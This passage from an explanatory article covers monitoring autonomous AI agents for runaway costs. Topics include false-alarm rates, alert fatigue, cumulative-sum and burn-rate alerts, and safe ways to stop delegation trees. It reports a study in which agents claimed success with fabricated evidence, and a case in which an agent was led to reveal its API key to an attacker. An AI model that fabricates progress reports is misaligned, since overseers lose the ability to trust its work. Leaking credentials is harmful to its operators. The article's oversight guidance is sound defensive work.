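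The two break-ins a day were an assumption, but a later measurement supports the same conclusion. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of one large security team in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. If each alert took ten minutes to check, people would spend nearly 1,700 hours for each alert linked to a true attack.

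Faster reviews help as much as fewer alerts do. AWS recommends writing an investigation guide for each type of alert, with the likely causes and the database queries to run. If the guide cut a review from ten minutes to five, the 18 hours of reviewing would fall to nine.

### Checking the same run many times

Axelsson admitted to having skirted the question of how much data counts as one event. The same question matters for agents, because a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can mean 0.1% of runs or 0.1% of checks. A monitor that checks a 100-turn run after every turn has 100 chances to raise a false alarm. If the checks were independent, the share of healthy runs flagged at least once would be

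1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%.

The company in the example would get about 950 false alarms a day instead of 10, and only 1% of its alerts would be real. Each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.001% to bring false alarms back down to 0.1% of runs.

Real checks are correlated because each one covers mostly the same history as the one before. For example, a run's total cost never falls, so a healthy run that is over a fixed cost threshold on turn 60 is still over it on turn 61. If all 100 checks always agreed, together they would flag 0.1% of healthy runs. If they behaved like ten independent checks, they would flag 1%. They could flag at most 10%, which would happen if no healthy run triggered more than one check.

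Turns in the same run are correlated, so false alarms come in clusters. One unusual but healthy run can trigger the same alert on 40 turns in a row, so the monitor should send one notification per run. Checks also tend to miss the same failures, so adding more of them helps less than it would if they were independent. Three independent checks that each catch half of all failures would together catch 87.5%. But if the first check misses a loop because the agent keeps rewording its searches, the next two will probably miss it too.

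Measuring the checks' combined false-alarm rate is safer than guessing how correlated they are. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) counts a successful run as a false alarm if any check flags it at any point. It records the highest score each successful run reached, then sets the threshold so that only the permitted share of those scores exceeds it. This accounts for any correlation between checks and for runs of different lengths.

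The method allows for an unlucky sample, so it needs roughly 3,000 successful runs for a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, about as many as testing a finished monitor requires. With the minimum number of runs, the threshold is the highest peak among them.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested this on maths and question-answering tasks, in which a failure is a wrong final answer. The figures below are for one set of questions, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%:

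| Method | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores from a judging model | 84% | 60% |
| Threshold set from the peaks of those scores | 36% | 12% |
| Full method | 78% | 31% |

The full method also learns from past runs how much more common a sequence of scores is in failing runs than in successful ones. The experiment gives good support for counting false alarms by run, but its 40% allowance is far too high for live alerts, and it doesn't show how many failures the method would catch at 0.1%.

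Using several detectors on every run can raise the false alarm rate, as repeating one check can. If five detectors each flag 0.1% of healthy runs, together they flag at most 0.5%, however strongly they are correlated. A company that wants to flag no more than 0.1% of healthy runs overall can therefore allow each of the five detectors to flag 0.02%.

*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) applies the same bound to ten tests that look for deterioration in language models. On held-out healthy data, the tests raised too many false alarms to meet the bound. The paper illustrates how easily this happens with a simulation of 12 independent signals, whose thresholds were set so that none raised an alarm on two healthy samples. On new data, the individual signals had false-alarm rates of 4% to 58%, and the group had a rate of 98.5%.

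### Weighing the cost of each mistake

Suppose pausing a healthy run costs $20, including the delay and ten minutes of somebody's time, while missing a failure costs $2,000. If a run has a probability *q* of failing, pausing it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × $20, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of *q* × $2,000. The two are equal when

*q* = 20 / (20 + 2,000) = 0.99%.

Software should therefore pause any run with more than about a 1% chance of failing, even though 99 out of 100 runs at that level are healthy. This assumes that the pause prevents the whole loss. If half the money has been spent when the alert fires, pausing saves only $1,000 and the threshold rises to about 2%.

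By this estimate, the monitor that raises 109 alerts a day is well worth having. It prevents losses of $19,000 a day, while its false alarms cost about $2,000.

The 1% threshold applies to each run, not to the average alert. As a company makes its monitor more sensitive, the extra alerts are less and less likely to be real. With some made-up recall figures, the change looks like this:

| False-alarm rate | Recall | Extra failures caught a day | Extra false alarms a day | Share of extra alerts that are real |
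|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| 1% | 95% | 1.5 | 90 | 1.6% |
| 5% | 98% | 0.3 | 400 | 0.08% |

Moving from the first row to the second saves $3,000 a day and costs $1,800, but moving from the second to the third saves $600 and costs $8,000. A company that looked only at the average would think the third setting was still above the 1% threshold, because 1.9% of all alerts at that setting would be real.

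#### Why the same alert doesn't justify a night call

Phoning someone at 3 a.m. costs much more than pausing a run. Suppose it costs $300, including overtime and slower work the next day. If the call prevented the full $2,000 loss, it would be worth making when the probability of failure was above 300/2,300, or 13%. An alert with a 1.6% chance of being real would not justify the call.

A call is worth even less if software has already paused the run and stopped the spending. If leaving the run paused until morning costs $50, a $300 call isn't worth making even when the failure is certain. Night calls make sense when the damage continues after the pause, for example because rented machines are still running or a thief is using a stolen key.

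AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* describes a similar division of work, in which software automatically isolates the agent above a set severity and people can later restore it.

Automatic action has drawbacks, especially if it ends a run permanently. On one set of maths problems, Sadhuka and colleagues' method saved 16% of the tokens by ending unpromising runs early, but it also lost 14% of the correct answers. At a 1% probability, a pause that a person can lift is much easier to justify than a permanent stop.

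#### When reviewers are the bottleneck

The $20 figure also leaves out how each alert affects the attention that other alerts receive. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this for a coding agent that sends risky actions to a person for approval. The test set contained 125 actions, and the penalty for letting a forbidden one through was 50 times the penalty for a false alarm. Sending almost everything to the reviewer gave the lowest total penalty. That partly reflects the test set, because two thirds of its actions needed approval or blocking, whereas failures in live work are rare. Turan also notes that a less extreme penalty ratio would change the result.

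The simulation then made the reviewer reliable for the first 25 reviews and steadily less reliable after that. When the software sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of actions. Turan assumed this fatigue instead of measuring it, so the result shows only that asking reviewers to check everything is worse than asking them to check less if they tire in this way.

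### Waiting for more evidence

A monitor can also reduce false alarms by waiting to see whether a signal lasts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is expensive when attackers are rare, and ignoring signals, which makes the detector useless.

#### Persistence rules

A persistence rule raises an alert only if a signal stays above its threshold for several checks in a row. If 1% of healthy readings are above the threshold and readings are independent, three in a row will be above it one time in a million. If each high reading has a 50% chance of being followed by another, this rises to one time in 400, which is still a quarter of the rate from alerting at the first high reading.

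With one check a minute, a three-check rule takes up to three minutes to fire. The accounting agent, at $830 a minute, would have spent about $2,500 by then. An agent that spends slightly too much for weeks may never trigger the rule, because no single reading crosses the threshold.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of its guidance on reliability engineering, advises against using persistence rules, which send an alert only after a problem has lasted a set time, to detect failing services. One reason is that the wait is the same however serious the problem is. In its example, a total outage uses up 140% of the month's permitted failures before a one-hour rule sends an alert. The timer also restarts whenever the reading returns to normal, so a service that fails completely for five minutes in every ten will never trigger a ten-minute rule. An agent could go undetected in the same way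 if it looped until it hit the provider's rate limit, waited, and then resumed looping.

#### Cumulative-sum tests

A cumulative-sum test adds up small excesses that would be unremarkable one at a time. After each reading, the software calculates

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *z* − *k*),

where *z* is how many standard deviations the reading is above normal and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alert fires when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4, a leak that begins at the third hourly reading might look like this:

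| Reading | *z* | Calculation | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.5, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0 − 0.6 − 0.5, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0 + 1.4 − 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.2 + 1.7 − 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 2.4 + 1.1 − 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 3.0 + 1.9 − 0.5 | 4.4 (alert) |

No reading is as much as two standard deviations above normal, so a simple warning at that level would have stayed silent.

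Raising *h* reduces false alarms but delays detection. If healthy readings are independent and follow a bell curve, a limit of 4 gives a false alarm about once every 340 readings and takes about eight readings to detect a steady rise of one standard deviation. A limit of 5 gives a false alarm about once every 940 readings and takes about ten to detect the same rise. With hourly readings, raising the limit from 4 to 5 therefore delays detection by about two hours and reduces false alarms from about one every two weeks to one every 39 days.

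Single-run costs are so skewed that the test works better on their logarithms or on fleet totals. Daily cycles also need to be removed first, or a busy afternoon will raise several readings in a row and trigger the alert.

The test reacts quickly to a sudden jump. A single reading ten standard deviations above normal raises *S* from 0 to 9.5. But with hourly readings, the accounting agent could spend its $50,000 before the next reading. The test also tends to miss small, sustained rises in spending. If the rise is only 0.3 standard deviations, the average reading lowers *S* by 0.2, so *S* keeps falling back to zero.

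#### Paired windows

Google recommends alerts based on the burn rate, which is how fast a service uses up the failures it is allowed over a period such as 30 days. At a burn rate of 1, the service uses exactly its allowance by the end of the period. An alert fires only when the burn rate is too high over both a long window and a short one, usually a twelfth as long. The long window shows that the problem is large enough to matter, and the short window shows that it is still happening.

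For agents, the allowance should cover spending above the baseline, not all spending. A team that uses its monthly budget exactly as planned has a burn rate of 1 every day, which is enough to sit on the edge of Google's lowest threshold. With an allowance of $7,200 a month for excess spending, or $10 an hour, Google's starting values become:

| Burn rate | Long window | Short window | Excess spending in the long window | Google's response |
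|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | $144 | Contact someone immediately |
| 6 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | $360 | Contact someone immediately |
| 3 | 24 hours | 2 hours | $720 | Ticket |
| 1 | 3 days | 6 hours | $720 | Ticket |

A ticket is an entry in a work queue that someone can deal with on the next working day.

The accounting agent would pass the first threshold in about ten seconds if cost data arrived continuously. Once the agent stopped, the alert would clear within about five minutes, whereas the one-hour window alone would keep it active for about an hour. Clearing quickly avoids waking people for problems that are already over, but a short, expensive burst can end and its alert can clear before anyone looks, so the monitor should keep a record of cleared alerts.

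Small, steady overspending takes much longer to detect. An agent that overspends by $12 an hour triggers only the last alert, after 60 hours. One that overspends by $9 an hour triggers none of them and wastes about $6,500 a month. The company should set the allowance knowing that it is accepting that loss.

Google warns that the method works badly with little traffic. If a service with a 99.9% target receives ten requests an hour, a single failure gives a burn rate of 100 for that hour. An agent with only a few runs a day has the same problem, because one expensive but healthy run can use up the hourly allowance. Google suggests combining small services that are likely to fail for the same reason, which would also work for small groups of similar agents.

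Some failures are too fast for any alert. A service that aims to work 99.999% of the time uses up the downtime it allows itself each month after 26 seconds of total outage, which is shorter than the interval between readings in many monitoring systems. Agents can fail just as quickly, so they also need hard limits.

Paired windows on live spending work well with a cumulative-sum test on daily fleet totals. The windows detect fast failures, and the test detects sustained increases in spending that are too small to exceed the allowance.

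### How people respond to frequent false alarms

Axelsson assumed that people would largely stop trusting a detector if half its alerts were false. The evidence came from research on power stations and factories, because nobody had tested the assumption for intrusion detection.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested the effect of the false alarm rate on 52 volunteers at a university, many of them students. They played junior security analysts and judged simulated alarms, each about an account that had logged in from two distant cities within an implausibly short time. They could pass each alarm to a senior analyst or dismiss it. The results exclude one person who failed an attention check. Each person judged 50 alarms. For 25 people, chosen at random, 50% of the alarms were false, and for the other 26, 86% were false.

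| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms passed on | 83% | 86% |
| Passed-on alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| All alarms judged correctly | 74% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The fall from 80% to 33% is mostly due to the base rate, meaning the share of alarms that were real, which was lower in the second group. People in the first group passed on roughly a fifth of their false alarms. If people in the second group, who saw 43 false alarms and seven real ones, had made mistakes at the same rates, about 39% of the alarms they passed on would have been real. The proportion of alarms judged correctly was almost the same in both groups.

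The second group also didn't catch significantly fewer real alarms. It caught 69% on average, compared with 78% for the first group, but a difference that size could be chance in such a small experiment. The clearest result is that people took 40% longer when more of the alarms were false. Nobody worked for more than an hour, so the experiment can't show how months of false alarms affect people.

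*Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) is an observational study at a children's hospital. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary, less than 1% of bedside alarms required action, and nurses took over ten minutes to respond on average. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia gives the average as seven minutes in its own summary, but adds that nurses responded to the important alarms in under a minute. Nurses also responded slightly more slowly with each hour of a shift.

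The nurses were evidently good at judging which alarms mattered, so their slow average response doesn't prove that they were ignoring emergencies. They could also use what they knew about the patient. An operator who receives only the words "cost anomaly" has no such context, which is a good reason to include the task, the spending and the latest progress in the alert.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a research review, found 48 studies that examined alerts. The effects were mostly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Some staff ignored alarms, and others switched them off. These counts don't show how large the effects were, but the review gives more reason to worry about long-term exposure to alerts than the one-hour experiment does.

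Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. Medical staff may be overloaded with work and uninformative alerts, or they may stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. Removing uninformative alerts should help with the overload, and grouping repeated alerts should help staff keep noticing them.

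#### Evidence from people who supervise agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the closest study to agent operations. Claude Code is a coding agent that, in manual mode, asks for permission before taking certain actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

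This is the strongest evidence that people supervising agents stop reading routine requests, but Anthropic published it to support making the automated check the default, and the testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 requests, because those who approve everything quickly could get there sooner.

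Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in normal use but reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. The contrast suggests that people pay more attention to occasional, substantial decisions than to frequent small ones. The 97% approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness, since most of the requests are probably safe.

A permission request appears before every risky action and blocks the user's work, whereas an anomaly alert appears only when something looks wrong. No published study seems to have measured how operators respond to alerts about agents' spending, loops or delegation. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on AI oversight in general as either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

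A company can test how its own reviewers handle alerts by planting known failures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends a similar test, in which known errors are planted in agents' output to see whether reviewers notice them. If a company plants one realistic failure a day and reviewers dismiss the alerts for six out of 20, they may be dismissing a similar share of the real ones. In that case, raising the threshold could catch more failures, even though the monitor would flag fewer.

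### Matching alerts to recipients

The thresholds below use the costs from the earlier example. The requirement that at least half of night calls be about real problems follows Axelsson's assumption about trust. A company should adjust it once it has measured how its own staff respond.

| Severity | Threshold | Evidence required | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual run | Probability of failure below 1% | One mildly unusual signal | Nobody; the software records it |
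| Slow leak | Cumulative-sum alert, or excess spending above the 24-hour or three-day limit | A lasting rise, after checking for changes in price, model or workload | The agent's owner, on the next working day |
| Suspected runaway run | Probability of failure above about 1% | One signal with a false-alarm rate measured over whole runs | Software, which pauses the run and messages the task owner |
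| Continuing damage | At least half of such alerts are real, and losses continue after the pause | Two kinds of evidence, such as rising costs and machines still running | The person on call, at any hour |
| Exhausted budget | The hard limit | The running total alone | Software, which blocks the next paid call |

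## Responding to an alert

An alert saves nothing until somebody or something stops the spending. If the agent spends at a steady rate, the loss by then is

loss = spending rate × (data delay + recognition time + reaction time).

The data delay is the time a charge takes to reach the monitor, and the recognition time is how much longer the alert rule takes to fire. Together they make up the detection delay. The reaction time runs from the alert until the spending stops.

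At $830 a minute, the accounting agent would spend about $12,500 while someone took 15 minutes to react. If the data also arrived a minute late and the rule took three more minutes to fire, the loss would be almost $16,000. Fifteen minutes is a reasonable time for someone to read the message, find the run and get permission to stop it. In the work that TechRadar covered, Forcepoint's researcher told customers that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely review how agents are designed. The person who answers the alert therefore needs access to both billing and design records, and the authority to stop the agent.

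| Case | Spending per minute | Loss in 19 minutes | Time to lose $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key, nearly $1 million in eight hours | $2,000 | $38,000 | 15 seconds |
| Accounting agent | $830 | $15,770 | 36 seconds |
| Stolen METR key | $20 | $380 | 25 minutes |
| DN42 agent | $4.50 | $86 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| Agent making one 5-cent call a minute | $0.05 | $0.95 | 7 days |

The third case happened to METR, the group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, an attacker found an exposed agent dashboard, got the agent to reveal its API key and used the key for about three weeks. METR valued the stolen usage at about $600,000, an average of about $20 a minute. At that rate, taking an hour to respond to an alert would have cost only about $1,200, so faster detection would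 have saved far more than a faster response.

A company can decide whether an agent needs a hard limit by dividing the largest loss it would accept by the fastest rate at which the agent could spend. This gives the time the agent would take to lose that amount. If that is shorter than the time people would take to react, the agent needs a hard limit. With an acceptable loss of $500 and a total delay of 19 minutes, the first two cases need one, and the other three could rely on alerts if somebody is awake to answer them. A growing delegation tree also needs a hard limit, because its spending rate keeps rising. If the number of agents triples every two minutes, spending per minute can rise about 240-fold in ten minutes.

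Spending can exceed even a hard limit. If an agent starts 50 calls at once and the software counts each cost only when the call finishes, calls at $3.30 each could take the job $165 over budget. The software can avoid this by reserving the highest possible cost of each call before it starts, then releasing whatever the call doesn't use.

### A budget that refills itself

Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, was at dinner in the summer of 2026 when he checked a dashboard on his phone and found that his weekend coding session had cost $1,000. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, reports that Jenkins had set his prepaid balance to refill by $1,000 whenever it ran out. Many of his staff needed approval to exceed their spending limits, but he had exempted himself.

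A prepaid balance is a hard limit on spending only if automatic refills are off. When they are on, the balance only determines how often the provider charges the card. An agent spending $830 a minute would trigger a new $1,000 charge every 72 seconds. Capping the number of refills each month, or requiring approval for the second one, would fix this.

The case is weaker evidence about runaway agents because Jenkins was steering the agent himself. He blamed the waste partly on conversations that drifted where he hadn't intended, as well as on the agent's mistakes and his choice of models. A loop detector might not have detected a problem, but a fixed weekend budget would have stopped the spending whatever the cause.

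### Responses short of a full stop

AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* recommends separate budgets for each cycle of reasoning, each task and each day. It also recommends slowing agents down or asking for approval before shutting them off, so that useful work can continue. AWS gives no measurements to support this advice, but it makes sense when most alerts are false. The possible responses run from almost free to very disruptive:

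| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Cost if the alert is false |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt the agent to change approach | One loop signal, such as several identical results | A few hundred tokens, and perhaps a good approach abandoned |
| Slow the agent | A high spending rate with no known cause | Minutes of delay |
| Block one tool | Repeated failures or identical results from that tool | An incomplete answer |
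| Pause for approval | More than about a 1% chance of failure, in the earlier example | About $20 |
| Stop the run | An exhausted budget, or confirmation that the task can't succeed | Unfinished work, and perhaps a half-done transaction |
| Revoke credentials | Calls that match no known run, or use of forbidden systems | Everything that uses the credential stops working |

#### Prompting

*Wink* (Nanda, Maddila et al., 2026) describes how Meta prompts its coding agents during a run. At fixed intervals, a second model reads the run so far and looks for loops, failed tool calls and departures from the user's instructions. If it finds a problem, the software adds advice to the agent's next input, for example to stop rereading an unchanged file and use the copy in its history. The agent keeps working during the check, so a healthy run isn't delayed.

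Nanda and colleagues used a model to judge whether agents recovered in 10,554 runs where they had received this advice. It judged that they recovered in 91% of runs with one prompt and 79% of runs with several. For loops and other reasoning problems, the rates were 94% and 74%. These rates probably overstate the benefit, because some agents would have recovered anyway and the model saw only the 15 steps after each prompt.

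The controlled tests found smaller effects. Over 15 days, sessions with the system switched on used 5.3% fewer tokens than those without it, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. In another test, 15.1% of checks found misbehaviour when the software gave advice, compared with 18.6% when it only monitored. The 5.3% token saving is averaged over all sessions, including those that never needed a prompt. Meta's classifiers found misbehaviour in about 29% of runs, so if those runs used an average number of tokens, prompting reduced their token use by about 18% on average.

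That is a good result for so little effort, but a prompt is only worth trying once or twice. In a sample of runs that hadn't recovered, Nanda and colleagues found that the agent had ignored the advice in 37% and ended the task too early in 22%. If the loop signal is still there about five turns after a prompt, the software should move on to a stronger response.

#### Slowing

Slowing an agent reduces the cost of responding late. The accounting agent made more than four calls a second. If the gateway had allowed one call every ten seconds once the rate looked abnormal, spending would have fallen from $830 to about $20 a minute, and taking 15 minutes to respond would have cost $300 instead of $12,500. The same limit would delay a healthy agent whose turns take four seconds by six seconds a turn, or ten minutes over 100 turns. Like a turn limit, a rate limit has to cover the whole job, including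 sub-agents.

#### Blocking one tool

A circuit breaker is software that blocks calls to a tool after repeated failures, waits, and then lets one trial call through. Normal calls resume if the trial succeeds, and the wait starts again if it fails. A breaker that opens after five failures and permits one trial a minute would let through about 65 calls in an hour to a tool that never works, compared with thousands from an agent that retries without a limit.

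After the software blocks a tool, the model can keep running, and the agent may spend another fifty turns requesting the tool and reading that it is unavailable. If the task can't continue without the tool, the software should pause the run as well.

A breaker can apply to one run or to every run. If one agent keeps sending an invalid account number, the tool still works for other runs, but a shared breaker would block them too. A shared breaker should open only when several unrelated runs fail.

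#### Pausing

A pause keeps the agent's history, so a person can resume the run if the alert was false. It should take effect between actions, because an agent frozen halfway through a database update may hold a lock that stops other programs from using the same records. Pauses also need a time limit, after which the software saves the work and closes the run.

### Arguments for and against automatic stops

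An automatic stop limits the loss even when nobody is watching, and most failing agents don't stop by themselves. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, using seven models in three agent programs. A model drafted labels marking where each failed run went wrong and where it could no longer recover, and people checked and corrected them.

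Half the failed runs had made their decisive mistake by step 7 and were beyond recovery by about step 12, but the median failed run lasted 27 steps. Only 18% ended soon after that point. Of all the wasted steps, 39% went on repairing the wrong problem and 29% on repeating the same failed approach.

In the same experiment, 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error, so automatically stopping agents at their first error would have ended most of the runs that went on to succeed. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed ones, and Zhao and colleagues suggest capping the effort an agent spends on recovery. A cap of five steps would cut off nearly half of the successful recoveries, so a prompt is sensible at that point, but a stop should come much later.

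It is also hard to recognise the point of no return while the agent is running. Zhao and colleagues gave a separate model the beginning of each run and asked whether the run was already beyond recovery. Its alerts were right 82% of the time, but it found at most 28.8% of the unrecoverable runs. Half the runs in this test had failed. If only one run in 1,000 were failing, about 1% of the alerts would be real, because the model wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of the early checks on successful runs. Such an alert is enough to justify a prompt or perhaps a pause, but not a permanent stop.

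Even a correct stop can do damage if it interrupts a series of linked actions. Suppose the software stops the invoice agent after it withholds a disputed payment but before it files the dispute with the courier. The company then has an unpaid bill and no dispute on record. If an agent makes a payment and stops before recording it, it may pay again when restarted.

Developers can reduce both risks. Each payment can carry a unique reference, so that the payment system ignores a second request with the same reference. For linked actions, the software can record the planned steps before starting and, after a stop, either complete or reverse them. If it can do neither, it should let the current pair of actions finish and block everything after them, because a few seconds' extra spending usually costs less than repairing the accounts.

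### Stopping a whole delegation tree

Stopping the agent named in the alert may achieve almost nothing. In the earlier tree, where each agent starts three sub-agents in two minutes, stopping only the root after six minutes would leave the other 39 agents running, and four minutes later there would be 363 agents instead of 364.

Stopping all 40 agents from a list can fail too. If a script takes two seconds to stop each agent and begins at the root, it needs 80 seconds to get through the list. The newest agents come last, and by then they may have started a few dozen more, none of which are on the list. A safe stop therefore begins by preventing new starts:

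1. *Block new sub-agents and paid calls.* The software marks the job's root identifier as closed, and the gateway and the program that starts agents refuse any request carrying it.
2. *Save the trace and the state.* This includes each agent's history, open sessions, unfinished actions and the list of live agents.
3. *Stop the whole tree.* Each agent gets a short time, perhaps 30 seconds, to finish an action that would be dangerous to interrupt. Then the software ends it by force.
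4. *Cancel queued and scheduled jobs.* Otherwise a request that was waiting in a queue may restart the work an hour later.
5. *Revoke the job's credentials.* This covers the keys it was given and any it created.
6. *Check for survivors.* Somebody compares running processes, rented machines and active keys with the job's identifier, and confirms that its spending has stayed at zero for several minutes.
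7. *Tell other systems.* Workflows that depend on the agent need to switch to a fallback instead of waiting for it or repeatedly calling it.

AWS recommends a similar sequence of saving the agent's memory and pending operations, revoking its credentials, and then notifying dependent workflows. Saving evidence before changing anything helps investigators, but a one-minute save would cost $830 if the accounting agent kept spending. Blocking new calls first prevents that spending and leaves the agent's memory largely intact.

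AWS lists stopping an agent without revoking its credentials as a common mistake, because the agent can be restarted with the same identity and permissions. It recommends attaching a deny-all rule to the agent's role. The role still exists, so investigators can see what the agent was allowed to do. This works best when each agent has its own role, since blocking a shared role also stops healthy agents.

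AWS also advises companies to require approval from more than one person before restoring an agent, and to test the whole procedure every quarter. A good test includes a sub-agent started by a shell script and a job waiting in a queue, because a stop command is most likely to miss these.

### Finding the cause

Once the software has paused or slowed the job, somebody has to work out what happened. It makes sense to start with the causes that can keep costing money while the run named in the alert is paused:

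| Order | Possible cause | First record to check | What points to it | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stolen key | The provider's usage for each key, beside the gateway's count | Calls that match no run | Revoke the key |
| 2 | Unintended multiplication | The job's live agents, then the cloud activity log | A count that is still rising | Block new agents and machines |
| 3 | Tool outage | Failures and identical results for each tool, across all runs | Several unrelated runs affected | Open the shared circuit breaker |
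| 4 | Loop | The last 20 or so steps of the run | Repeated steps or results and no progress | Prompt once, then pause |
| 5 | Hard task | Measured progress since the alert | Progress continues | Raise this run's budget |

After revoking a stolen key, the company has to close the leak. If METR had replaced its key without fixing the dashboard, the attacker could have asked the agent for the new one. The company should also check any account created since the first unexplained call, because thieves may have prepared another way in. Markovic reports that some created extra accounts after breaking in, including one disguised as an internal tool for optimising bills, which someone investigating a sudden rise in cost might easily have thought harmless.

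Several causes can occur at once. For example, a broken search tool can put an agent in a loop and get its sub-agents stuck too. Stopping the sub-agents ends the largest expense, but the next job will fail in the same way until somebody repairs the tool.

An agent's own account is poor evidence of whether it is stuck in a loop or working on a hard task. Zhao and colleagues found that in 26% of the failed runs, agents claimed success with fabricated evidence, usually from the point of no return onwards. The reviewer should rerun the tests or count the finished invoices instead of asking the agent about its progress.

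AWS recommends separate investigation guides. Without them, teams tend to respond to every alert the same way, for example by restarting the agent. A restart may clear a confused history, but it won't repair a broken tool or disable a stolen key.

### One alert from start to finish

Suppose the monthly invoice job normally costs $6.00, most of it for sub-agent C's searches of the courier's website. At the turn size and price used earlier, without caching, C's first turn costs 1 cent, and each later turn costs 1 cent more than the one before.

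This month, the courier redesigns its website while C is working. From turn 21, every search returns an empty page without an error. C rewords its searches, so hashes of the calls find no repeats, but the software is also counting identical results:

| C's turn | What happens | Money wasted so far |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | The first empty page | $0.21 |
| 30 | Ten identical results; the software prompts C to try another source or report the problem | $2.55 |
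| 35 | Five more empty pages; the software pauses the whole job and messages its owner | $4.20 |

The message gives the task, the money spent ($7.50 for the whole job), the last progress (212 of 240 invoices checked) and the reason for the pause (15 empty results in a row). The owner is in a meeting and answers 40 minutes later. The delay uses no more tokens because the job is paused.

The owner follows the triage order. The provider's count of calls matches the gateway's, so a stolen key is unlikely. The job has its usual number of agents. But two unrelated jobs have also been getting empty pages from the same search tool since that morning. The owner opens the courier's website, sees the new design and asks a developer to repair the tool. The software then resumes the job from its saved state without rechecking the 212 finished invoices.

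A spending alert at four times the job's normal cost would have fired at $24. By then, C would have reached turn 68 and wasted more than $20. The alert on ten identical results fired much sooner, but the team checks whether ten was the right threshold. In the last 300 healthy runs that used the tool, no agent received more than four empty pages in a row. The team lowers the threshold to six and replays those runs. They produce no false alarms, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 1%.

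With the new threshold, the prompt would have come after $1.41 of waste instead of $2.55, a tiny saving for a monthly job. The team gets more from adding an hourly test that searches for a known parcel and opens the shared circuit breaker if the page comes back empty, since that protects every job that uses the tool. The team also adds the incident to the monitor's tests.

### How many companies have these controls

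From 27 August to 5 September 2026, the technology services company Cognizant (2026) surveyed 250 people who manage technology spending at companies in the United States, Britain and India. All were directors or above, and their companies had annual revenue of at least $500 million.

| Survey result | Share |
|---|---|
| Had seen an agent session go beyond expected cost or activity | 97% |
| Had seen one materially affect the budget or operations | 36% |
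| Had automatic loop or retry breakers | 32% |
| Had a defined point at which a person steps in, for most workflows | 46% |

The 97% figure can't show that runaway agents are the norm. Cognizant presents it that way on a page that promotes its own product for controlling AI costs, but a company counts towards the figure after a single session that cost more than expected. Healthy runs of the same task can differ so much in cost that almost any company with enough agents would qualify. Cognizant doesn't report what share of sessions ran over or how many of those were stuck.

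The 36% is more informative, although each respondent decided what "materially" meant. The figure for loop breakers, the least common safeguard in the survey, is probably the most useful, because people are more likely to know whether their company has a control than why a session was expensive. Sampling error alone would be about six percentage points either way for a random sample of 250, and Cognizant chose people with good visibility of their company's AI spending. The survey also left out smaller companies, which may well have fewer controls.
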